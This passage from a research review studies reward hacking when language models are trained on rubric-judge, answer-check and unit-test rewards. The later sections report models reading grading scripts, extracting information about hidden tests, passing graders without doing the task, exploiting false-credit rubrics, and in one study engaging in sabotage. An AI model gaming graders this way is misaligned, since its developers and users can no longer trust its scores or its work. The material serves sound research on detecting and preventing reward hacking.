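The panel's accuracy is another limit. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the panel members and training judges against about 3,200 expert verdicts each in medicine and science, using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. The panel members were hardly better than the strong judge, so some of the exploitation measured in the strong-judge runs may be panel error. The weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5. The results of the weak-judge runs are more convincing because the exploitation rate rose during training, which a constant panel error would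 not explain.

A policy might also learn to fool the panel. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which policies trained with reasoning models as judges produced responses that also fooled the stronger judge used to check them. The Scale AI researchers trained each policy only once and did not compare these policies with any trained on answer-check rewards.

### Easy points in place of essential ones

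*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar decline but attributes much of it to the weighted sum, which lets a response make up for a missing decision with easier advice. The paper measured this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

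Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol. A group earns its weight only if the response satisfies all of its criteria:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$, and $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$. If a group has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, a response that misses only the first gets 5 of 10 points under a weighted sum but 0 under the grouped reward.

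Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' consensus criteria. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it, so length alone does not explain the loss. ProRubric also rewrites each group and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on the consensus criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still below the untrained model's 54.1. The policy trained with the ordinary rubric answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, while the ProRubric policy wrote 5,300 characters and met both.

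Adding up scores for separate criteria therefore explains part of the decline. Grouping criteria has a drawback, though, because the judge must confirm several conditions at once, and the most common judge error in the Scale AI study was accepting a criterion that was only partly met.

The damage also depended on the subject. In medicine, two judges from different companies, working without a rubric, preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of comparisons. In writing, they almost always preferred the trained policy. In science, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%, so verdicts without a rubric can depend heavily on the choice of judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained each of its main policies three times, so the medical result is unlikely to be due to one unusual run.

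### Finding loopholes before training

Some rubrics reward false statements. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19 outcomes and supplied documents that did not contain this number. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit for "0.0%" because, according to the rubric, no prevention trials existed. An attacking model gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained that the evidence supported no estimate scored 36.

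Across 150 tasks of this kind, the attacker exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models had written them. It never succeeded on 45 hard tasks when the rubrics followed the benchmark's own account of what the evidence supported. These rates are uncertain, because changing the model that judged whether an answer was dishonest moved one rate from 33% to 76% with the same answers and scores. The attacker could also read the rubric, whereas a policy in training has to discover the rubric's weaknesses through trial and error.

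Such attacks can help repair a rubric. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write two answers. One was as useless as possible while still meeting the criteria, and the other was an honest answer written without seeing them. If the honest answer did not outscore the useless one by at least 0.20, the model revised the task and added criteria that favored the honest answer. About a third of the 12,147 exploits contained wrong content that no criterion penalized. Another third depended on loosely worded criteria, such as one that begins "mentions that", which a keyword alone may satisfy.

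Training on model-written tasks with unrepaired rubrics raised a 27-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted score on HealthBench Professional from 37.4 to 39.2. The full method raised it to 51.6, but that method also uses feedback from training to improve later tasks and rubrics. In the experiment that separated the effects of these parts, which used a 9-billion-parameter model, the attacks contributed only 2.7 of the 10.9 points gained over the unrepaired version.

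*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar cycle of attack and repair, and training with its rubrics produced the best policy in 13 of 15 comparisons. One example in the paper shows the limits of this approach. A rubric that only checks whether a response names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to a response that also places Paris in Asia. Adding a criterion about the continent catches that error, but the next response may contain a different false remark.

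### Telling excellent responses from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a rubric most needs to be accurate about the best responses. Their analysis assumes that training reaches the ideal balance between a high reward and a small change from the starting model. Each response's probability is then its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the total is 1, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at the start, the share of the trained policy's responses that come from the top tenth is

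$$\frac{e^{1/\beta} - e^{0.9/\beta}}{e^{1/\beta} - 1}$$

If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, KL-regularized training with $\beta = 0.1$ puts 63% of the probability on the top 10% of responses and less than 1% on the lower half. Mistakes in ranking poor responses therefore hardly matter. But if the reward reverses the order of the best 40%, strong optimization pushes the policy toward responses at the 60th percentile of quality.

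To improve accuracy at the top, the researchers had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of strong responses and turn the differences into criteria. For one patient with serious symptoms, two responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 health prompts:

| Rubric | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0 |
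| Refined with one pair of good responses | 22.4% | 29.1 |
| Refined with one pair of excellent responses | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Refined with four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Refined with four excellent pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 35.1 |

Rubrics refined with four pairs of excellent responses agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences on 48% to 49% of pairs of high-quality responses, compared with 40.3% for unrefined rubrics, counting ties as errors. In longer runs, the performance of policies trained on the most refined rubrics also began to decline later. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons used to calculate win rates, so HealthBench provides more independent evidence, although it also scores responses with rubrics.

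Comparing excellent responses cannot reveal every loophole in a rubric, because a poor response might earn a top score in a way that no excellent response would. Researchers can search for such cases by deliberately attacking the rubric. Rezaei and colleagues updated their rubrics during training, so the criteria can be adjusted to what the policy is currently writing.

### Judges with planted biases

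Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting and when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL in which they plant one bias at a time. The reward is

$$R = J + \alpha b$$

where $J$ is the ordinary judge's score, $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each of these on instruction following and on health questions, and the policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs.

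| Planted bias | Task | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means it was equally common in both. Hacking began later when the feature was rarer in successful responses, probably because ordinary training then did little to reinforce it. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

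A short run without visible hacking is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe. *Rubrics as Rewards*, for example, trained for 300 steps, and both self-praise runs took longer than that to show a problem.

The hacking also reduced performance. Without a planted bias, training raised the score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, from 31.7 to 33.3. With a planted bias, the score fell to between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, training without a bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. With the other two planted biases, the HealthBench score still rose slightly.

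Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language-model agent could tell from training logs when the hacking began, without knowing which bias they had planted. The agent compared early and late responses, formed a hypothesis and then narrowed down the starting step. It detected the hacking in all six cases and located the start with an average error of 20 steps, whereas simpler monitors that examined the policy's reasoning one step at a time missed three cases. The planted biases were more clear-cut than real ones, since each gave a fixed bonus for one recognizable feature.

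### Knowing when to stop

A developer who could tell when the policy had stopped improving could end the training there. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric and sample ten responses to each test prompt. They then measure how probable the policy finds these responses with and without the rubric in view:

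$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy's responses without the rubric become more like those it would write with the rubric.

In all four main runs, this signal closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, even when the panel's had leveled off. In the weak-judge medical runs, which covered three policy sizes, the practical benefit was small. Checkpoints chosen by the training judge's score had panel scores 0.45% to 1.81% below the best, while those chosen by this signal were at most 0.13% below.

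The signal also measures progress only against the rubric, so it cannot detect what the rubric leaves out. With the strong medical judge, the signal kept improving until the end of the run, but when the panel judged without rubrics, it preferred the original model to the final policy.

The same measurements suggest that the original model could already do much of what the rubrics rewarded. It scored 0.75 with the panel when given the medical criteria as instructions. Without those instructions, the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38.

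### Rubric Dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly remove a fixed share of a prompt's criteria at each training step and score all of the prompt's rollouts on the rest. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then increases the reward only some of the time.

Suppose two responses each score 6 points above their group's average, one with a 6-point lead on a single criterion and the other with a 1-point lead on each of six. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 3 points. The first is either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3.0, while the second has a standard deviation of 1.2. Dropout therefore gives a noisier signal for responses whose lead depends on one criterion. The researchers offer this as intuition, not as a proven mechanism.

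They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade responses on HealthBench-Hard and on ResearchQA, a set of questions about research topics. These are the scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
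| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the peaks in medicine and raised them by about two points in science, but it slowed the decline that followed. The gain of 7 points in science is substantial, but the medical gains are less certain. The largest, 3.0 points, came from a 4-billion-parameter policy that scored 26.2 with 50% dropout and 23.2 without it, but a second dropout run of the same kind scored 23.1.

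Dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score by 0.5 points, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. A method that gives more weight to the criteria on which rollouts differ most lowered it by 1.2 points. Both drops are smaller than the gap between the two repeated runs.

Rubrics often state the same requirement more than once, which weakens dropout. If two criteria are equivalent and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together. Doing so improved on ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points across six comparisons. The largest gain again involved the weaker of the two repeated runs, and averaging both runs of each method reduces that gain to about 0.9 points.

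In science, stopping training early would have helped more than dropout. The ordinary run lost 17 points between its peak and its late average, and dropout recovered at most 7 of them. Finding the peak requires an independent measure such as the stronger judge, which costs at least 20 times as much per token but is needed only for occasional tests.

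## How models exploit answer checks and unit tests, and how the two compare

Models can still hack the reward when a program replaces the judge, because the program applies its rule exactly but the rule may cover only part of the task. If the tests for a sorting function never use an empty list, a function that crashes only on empty lists earns full reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when training on an incomplete check makes a policy worse, and how much auditing some of the accepted responses helps.

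### False rejections and false acceptances

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite an analysis in which more than 38% of the responses rejected by a rule-based mathematics checker were correct. The survey by Gupta and Joshi reports that such checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. These figures are not directly comparable because the first is a share of rejected responses and the second is a share of correct answers. If a policy is right 80% of the time and the checker rejects 14% of its right answers and all of its wrong ones, about 36% of all rejections are mistakes.

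A policy can often recover from false rejections by learning the format the checker expects. False acceptances are more harmful, especially on hard problems. Suppose a test suite passes 1% of faulty programs. About 1% of passing programs are then faulty on a problem the policy solves half the time, compared with 91% on a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts. If only one program in a group of eight passes, GRPO gives that program an advantage of +2.65 whether or not it is correct.

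Cai and colleagues describe a faulty check by two rates: $\rho_0$, the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, and $\rho_1$, the probability that it rejects a right one. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \rho_0 + (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\,c$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. Random errors of this kind weaken the training signal without reversing it.

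Real errors are less random. In measurements that Cai and colleagues cite, language-model judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with one stock phrase. A policy can learn to exploit such an error by writing the phrase, which it couldn't do if the errors were random.

To study errors that depend on an answer's format, the researchers corrupted the reward check used to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The corrupted check accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of right answers in ordinary formats and 45% in riskier ones, such as decimals. Training with this check lowered average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. When the researchers reweighted the updates to account for false rejections, training raised accuracy to 31.9%. The reweighted run also bypassed GRPO's usual rescaling of rewards, which may explain part of the difference.

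They then trained four policies without artificial errors, using a rule-based check, a language-model judge, or the rule-based check with appeals. In the appeals, a small model called TinyV re-examined rejected answers. The last column adds the correction for false rejections.

| Policy | Before | Rule-based check | Judge | Check with appeals | Appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
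| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Every policy did worse when trained with the judge than with the rule-based check, and the Llama model ended below its starting point. The other three gained 59%, 79% and 28% as much as they did with the check. Agnihotri and Kapoor got much closer to the answer key with a 27-billion-parameter judge, so the weak results here may come from using a small judge, probably the 1.5-billion-parameter TinyV.

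More surprisingly, three of the four policies did worse with the appeals than with the uncorrected check, even though the appeals should have restored rewards that the policies had earned. TinyV may have accepted wrong answers along with right ones. If so, a few false acceptances hurt the policies more than the recovered answers helped them.

### When reward rises while correctness falls

Moya and colleagues consider a check that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the probability that the check accepts a response, which is also the average reward, and let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is then $p(1-q)$. It falls during training whenever

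$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

where the dots denote rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as errors take up more of the accepted responses, and the right side is the correctness gained as the policy passes the check more often.

Suppose the check accepts 60% of responses, and 30% of the accepted responses are wrong. If the acceptance rate rises by 1 point per step and the error rate among accepted responses rises by 2 points, the share of responses that are both accepted and correct gains 0.7 points from the first change and loses 1.2 from the second. The policy gets worse by half a point per step, while the reward rises steadily.

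It is not obvious why the share of errors should grow at all, since an accepted error and a correct response earn the same reward. The reason is that all responses depend on the same parameters, so reinforcing one kind also changes the probability of the others. Moya and colleagues show that the share grows if

$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

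Here $\bar{s}$ is the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the log-probability of a group of responses. The groups are accepted errors ($H$), correct responses ($G$) and rejected responses ($N$). The first term is positive if the change that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct responses. This could happen when a shortcut shares features with the real method but is easier to learn. The second term is never negative and grows with the share of accepted errors, so a policy that already makes many of them tends to make more.

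In simulations with a simplified policy, the effect of training on correctness depended heavily on the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. When that share was 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Hard programming problems may resemble the last case, because a faulty program is much more likely to pass the tests than the model is to write a correct one.

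Moya and colleagues also prove that these errors cannot be identified from the training record alone. Training never uses information about whether a response is actually correct, so the prompts, responses, rewards and parameters would be the same if every accepted response were right. The theorem holds for every way of dividing the accepted responses into right and wrong, including absurd ones. A programmer can often tell which programs cheat by reading the code, but this takes knowledge that the test results don't contain.

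An audit provides this knowledge by determining whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues calculate the parameter change that would make the errors found by the audit less probable, remove the part that would change how fast acceptance rises, and add the rest to the normal update. Because total acceptance keeps rising at the same rate, any probability taken from errors goes to correct responses. In one simulation, a version without the removal step initially suppressed correct responses too.

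They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B with a task in which the model replaces a sequence of digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After ordinary GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of responses on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted response raised the share of correct responses to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

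This is encouraging about how much auditing is needed, but the task was unusually favorable. Every prompt offered the same shortcut, so each audited error probably helped correct all the others. A policy that exploits real test suites may use many unrelated tricks, and auditors make mistakes. The researchers had also fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct and hint-copying examples, which made the initial problem worse than usual. Their guarantee also assumes no false rejections, which are the most common fault of mathematical answer checks.

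### Passing tests without solving the task

Models find gaps in real graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run with no safety training. On tests designed to reveal such behavior, the checkpoints looked for or read the grading script in up to a third of samples, and 39% to 42% of transcripts ended in an action aimed at the grader. One checkpoint added irrelevant code because a hidden grading file checked for it.

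Højmark and colleagues also describe an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, by the testing organization METR. The model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

Finished models vary widely in how often they get a high score without completing the task. The startup Gray Swan measured this rate in 25 scenarios and found 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting. The spread suggests that developers can do a lot to prevent the behavior. It doesn't show how much of the behavior comes from training with answer checks, because the models also differ in their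 data, safety training and much else.

An experiment at Anthropic comes closer to testing the cause. The essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts how Qi and others deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst automatically graded environments they could find. This model cheated on graded tasks but did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests unrelated to grading. It misbehaved on those tests too when the prompt mentioned a grade and the environment contained a visible grader.

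*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an earlier Anthropic experiment with a more alarming result. After MacDiarmid and others trained a model on Anthropic's production coding environments, it also engaged in sabotage and cooperated with malicious actors. The experiment included fine-tuning on synthetic documents, so the coding environments were not the only influence on the model.

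### Learning to aim at the grader

A policy that cheats only when it sees a grader may have learned something more general than individual tricks. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe in normal training, because a model that seeks reward and one that tries to do what its developers want behave the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

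The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The two authorities had to disagree because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. In trials on models trained to please a known authority, the method correctly identified that authority.

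The test gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late o3 checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Averaged over 14 evaluations, it also grew for harmless choices of coding style. The model's choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

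Højmark and colleagues also compared an ordinary version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with one trained to cheat on tests. The ordinary version shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 points and the version trained to cheat by 86, so training a model to exploit one grader may make it respond more to graders in general. The o3 result comes from a single training run, the strength of the trend varied between tasks, and the study did not include a run trained on rubrics.

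Developers never directly reward a model for paying attention to the grader, but this habit can become more common if it tends to accompany high scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a small simulated policy trained by GRPO. A trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with action quality and less common when the correlation was negative.

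The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar idea to forecast such changes. The forecast combines how common a behavior is before reinforcement learning with its selective advantage, meaning how many standard deviations its reward lies above the alternatives in the same group. Measurements taken before the first update predicted whether training would amplify or suppress a misbehavior under different reward functions. The related formula for reward gains has one constant, fitted on a single run, and its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. A developer could make the same measurements for a known exploit of a test suite or a rubric before paying for a full run.

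*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, supports the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In this model, reward-seeking reasoning can dominate by the end of training if there is enough diversity, however rare it is at the start.

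A calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose a shortcut works on one of ten equally common task types, while trying to work out what the grader rewards works on all ten. If both strategies have the same advantage wherever they apply and don't interfere with each other, the log-odds of the general strategy rise ten times as fast. Even if its odds start a thousand times lower, it catches up by the time the shortcut's odds have roughly doubled. With only one task type, both grow at the same rate and the general strategy never catches up.

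This may matter for runs that mix answer checks, unit tests and rubric judges. Each grader has its own weaknesses, so a trick that works on only one would earn less reward over the whole run. Working out what the current grader accepts would help on every prompt. Mixing graders could therefore reduce particular exploits while encouraging models to work out what each grader accepts. This is an inference from a toy model and from one training run in which nobody varied the mixture of graders.

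### Comparing answer checks with rubrics

When a math problem has a known answer, nearly every answer a rule-based checker accepts is right. By contrast, the weak medical judge in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues often credited responses for criteria they did not meet, even before training. Unit tests fall somewhere between the two, since they can also accept faulty programs. The rule-based check covers only the final answer, though, so it gives full reward to solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning.

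When an answer check wrongly accepts a response, the response earns the full reward, whereas a rubric judge's mistake on one criterion adds only that criterion's weight. But when responses are nearly tied, GRPO's rescaling can make even that small lead determine the update.

The share of unearned credit can grow under either type of reward, as it did with the weak rubric judge and in the digit task. Whether it grows seems to depend less on the type of reward than on how often the policy already makes the error and how much easier the error is than the real task.

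Exploits of answer checks are clearly easier to detect than exploits of rubrics when someone can write a better check. A developer can keep some tests out of training and run them on the finished programs, or compare mathematical answers by a more flexible method. Finding unearned rubric credit requires a better judge or a human expert, and finding what a rubric leaves out requires someone to reconsider what makes a good response. With either reward, the ordinary score is a poor guide to whether a model is exploiting it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports cases where normal performance held steady or improved while a hidden shortcut spread, and some of the shortcuts became harder to remove once the model had learned them.

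Fixing an answer matcher also takes less work than fixing a test suite, because one new rule for fractions applies to every problem. A test suite, like a rubric, is usually written for a single prompt, so a new test for one problem doesn't improve the checks on others. The theorem about training records should also apply to rubrics, since training on a judge's scores gives the policy no information about whether it deserved the credit. In both cases, developers need an independent source of information.

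A stronger grader helps a rubric more than it helps an answer matcher. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge made far fewer errors than the weak one, but it could not make up for what the rubric left out. Answer matchers already accept few wrong answers, and the experiment with appeals suggests that making them more lenient can backfire. More tests can expose faulty programs, but if the policy can read the tests or the grading script, the developer also has to block that access.

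The two kinds of grader can also catch each other's errors, which is an argument for hybrid rewards. Rubric criteria exposed a flaw in the Matplotlib patch that the project's tests missed, and programs are much better than judges at counting words.

Some experiments trained the same model on the same tasks with both kinds of grader, but they mostly measured final accuracy. Simonds and colleagues did observe exploitation, though with a judge that had no rubric. Dash and colleagues used rubrics, but their final scores combine the effects of judge errors, poor checklists and exploitation.

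The published hacking rates cannot be compared directly because they measure different things under different conditions. The 65% for the weak medical judge is a share of newly credited rubric weight. The one third for o3 is a share of samples on tests meant to provoke hacking. In the digit task, 98% of accepted responses were wrong, but they exploited a shortcut that the researchers planted. A direct comparison would require training two copies of one policy on the same programming problems, one with unit tests and one with a rubric, then using tests hidden from both to measure what share of each copy's reward was unearned.

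## Crossing the training prompts with the kind of reward

Developers mostly use answer checks on mathematics problems and rubrics on open-ended requests. Models trained in these two ways therefore differ in both prompts and reward, and it is hard to tell which difference mattered. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training the same starting model on several combinations of prompts and rewards. They compared the answer check with a reward model rather than a rubric, so applying the results to rubrics requires some further assumptions.

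### Three sets of prompts and two kinds of reward

Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used 5,000 prompts. The Math prompts were competition problems. The Web prompts were questions from many subjects, mainly science and engineering but also business and history. The Chat prompts were ordinary requests to an assistant, such as help with a school science project or affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Only 4.4% of the Chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics.

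The Math and Web prompts came with reference answers. A program compared the policy's final answer with the reference for Math, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did so for Web. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the whole response without a reference answer, so it could handle all three kinds of prompt. Every run used Proximal Policy Optimization with the same settings for 60 rounds of 1,024 responses.

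Yin and colleagues did not apply an answer check to the Chat prompts, because a request for hotel recommendations, for example, has no answer key. Their conclusion that answer checks leave open-ended quality low "regardless of the prompts" therefore rests on two sets of prompts with reference answers. Developers can work around the lack of an answer key by turning open-ended knowledge into questions with short answers, which is roughly what the Web prompts are, or by checking only the requirements that a program can verify, such as the number of bullet points. Both kinds of check cover less than the original request.

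### Similar mathematics, very different conversation

In the table, AIME is the average score over the 2024 to 2026 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. HumanEval and MBPP contain short programming problems. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard contain open-ended requests. A judge compares each response with one from a version of GPT-4, and the score is the win rate, which AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for response length.

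| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 44.1% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Math | Answer check | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 61.1% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 57.6% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Web | Answer check | 77.6% | 12.1% | 84.2% | 62.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
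| Web | Reward model | 78.6% | 11.4% | 78.0% | 56.1% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Half Math, half Chat | Reward model | 78.6% | 12.9% | 81.1% | 56.6% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Half Math, half Chat | Answer check on Math, reward model on Chat | 81.0% | 14.1% | 81.7% | 59.6% | 46.5% | 76.3% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 56.4% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on Chat prompts with the reward model raised mathematics accuracy almost as much as training on mathematics prompts with an answer check (RLVR). Averaged over four benchmarks (the two in the table plus OlympiadBench and Minerva Math), accuracy rose from 38.4% to 45.7% with the Chat prompts and to 45.8% with RLVR.

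Most of the smaller differences in the mathematics columns could be noise. When Yin and colleagues repeated the run that trained on a mixture of Math and Chat with the reward model, MATH500 changed by 2.0 points and AIME by 1.5. RLVR's lead of 2.6 points over the Chat policy on AIME is not much larger, and the Chat policy did better on the 2024 edition. On MBPP, policies trained only with the reward model scored about 5 points lower than those trained only with answer checks. But a Chat policy trained with a smaller reward model reached 61.4%, so this gap may depend on the choice of reward model.

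The open-ended results differ much more. Replacing the answer check with the reward model raised AlpacaEval by 4.4 points on Math prompts and by 12.7 on Web prompts. The gain may be larger on Web prompts because two explanations of an economics question can differ in more ways than two solutions to an equation. With the reward model, scores kept rising as the share of Chat prompts grew. Models trained with answer checks scored at most 35.1%, and more data did not seem to help, since General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained with answer checks on 46 times as many Web-type prompts, scored 30.3%.

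On Arena-Hard, the Chat policy still led RLVR by 77.0% to 62.8% after an adjustment for length and formatting, so longer answers alone don't explain its advantage. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but also rated the Chat policy higher. However, the reward model was trained on people's preferences, and these tests also measure preferences, so they favor training with that model much as a mathematics test favors training with an answer check.

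Much of the answer check's large gain on open-ended tasks probably comes from the model learning to behave like an assistant. Before training, 25.6% of the base model's Arena-Hard responses reached the length limit. After RLVR on Math, 3.2% did. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to hold a conversation, answer checks raised AlpacaEval from 20.8% to about 23% and hardly changed Arena-Hard. The reward model with Chat prompts raised AlpacaEval to 35.1% and Arena-Hard to 45.9%. This model's mathematics scores barely moved under any reward, so the near-tie in mathematics is a result about Qwen models. It recurred with Qwen3-8B-Base, where the Chat policy scored 81.0% on MATH500 and the RLVR policy 82.4%.

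In the mixed runs, with half Math and half Chat prompts, a hybrid reward that used the answer check for the Math half raised MATH500 from 78.6% to 81.0% and lowered AlpacaEval from 54.0% to 46.5%, compared with using only the reward model. Yin and colleagues describe this as a small gain in mathematics with some loss in conversation. But a repeat of the run with only the reward model scored 80.6% on MATH500 and 52.5% on AlpacaEval, so the gain in mathematics may be noise, while the loss in conversation looks real.

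### What must hold for the result to extend to rubrics

None of these runs used a rubric, so applying their results to rubric rewards requires assuming that a judge with a rubric would reward roughly the same qualities as a reward model trained on preferences.

This assumption is mild for mathematics. Rubric training has already raised scores on some checkable science questions, and training on requests about travel and cooking produced nearly the full gain with a reward model that had no access to the answers. If so little information about correctness is enough, a rubric would probably work too, but matching RLVR would then be weak evidence of the rubric's quality.

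The assumption is more doubtful for open-ended tasks. A reward model scores the response as a whole, while a rubric scores only the listed features. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, rubric training produced medical answers that scored higher on the rubrics, but judges without rubrics preferred the original model's answers. A reward model may also reward correct reasoning because its training data contained many comparisons between right and wrong answers, while a rubric about tone and completeness might not.

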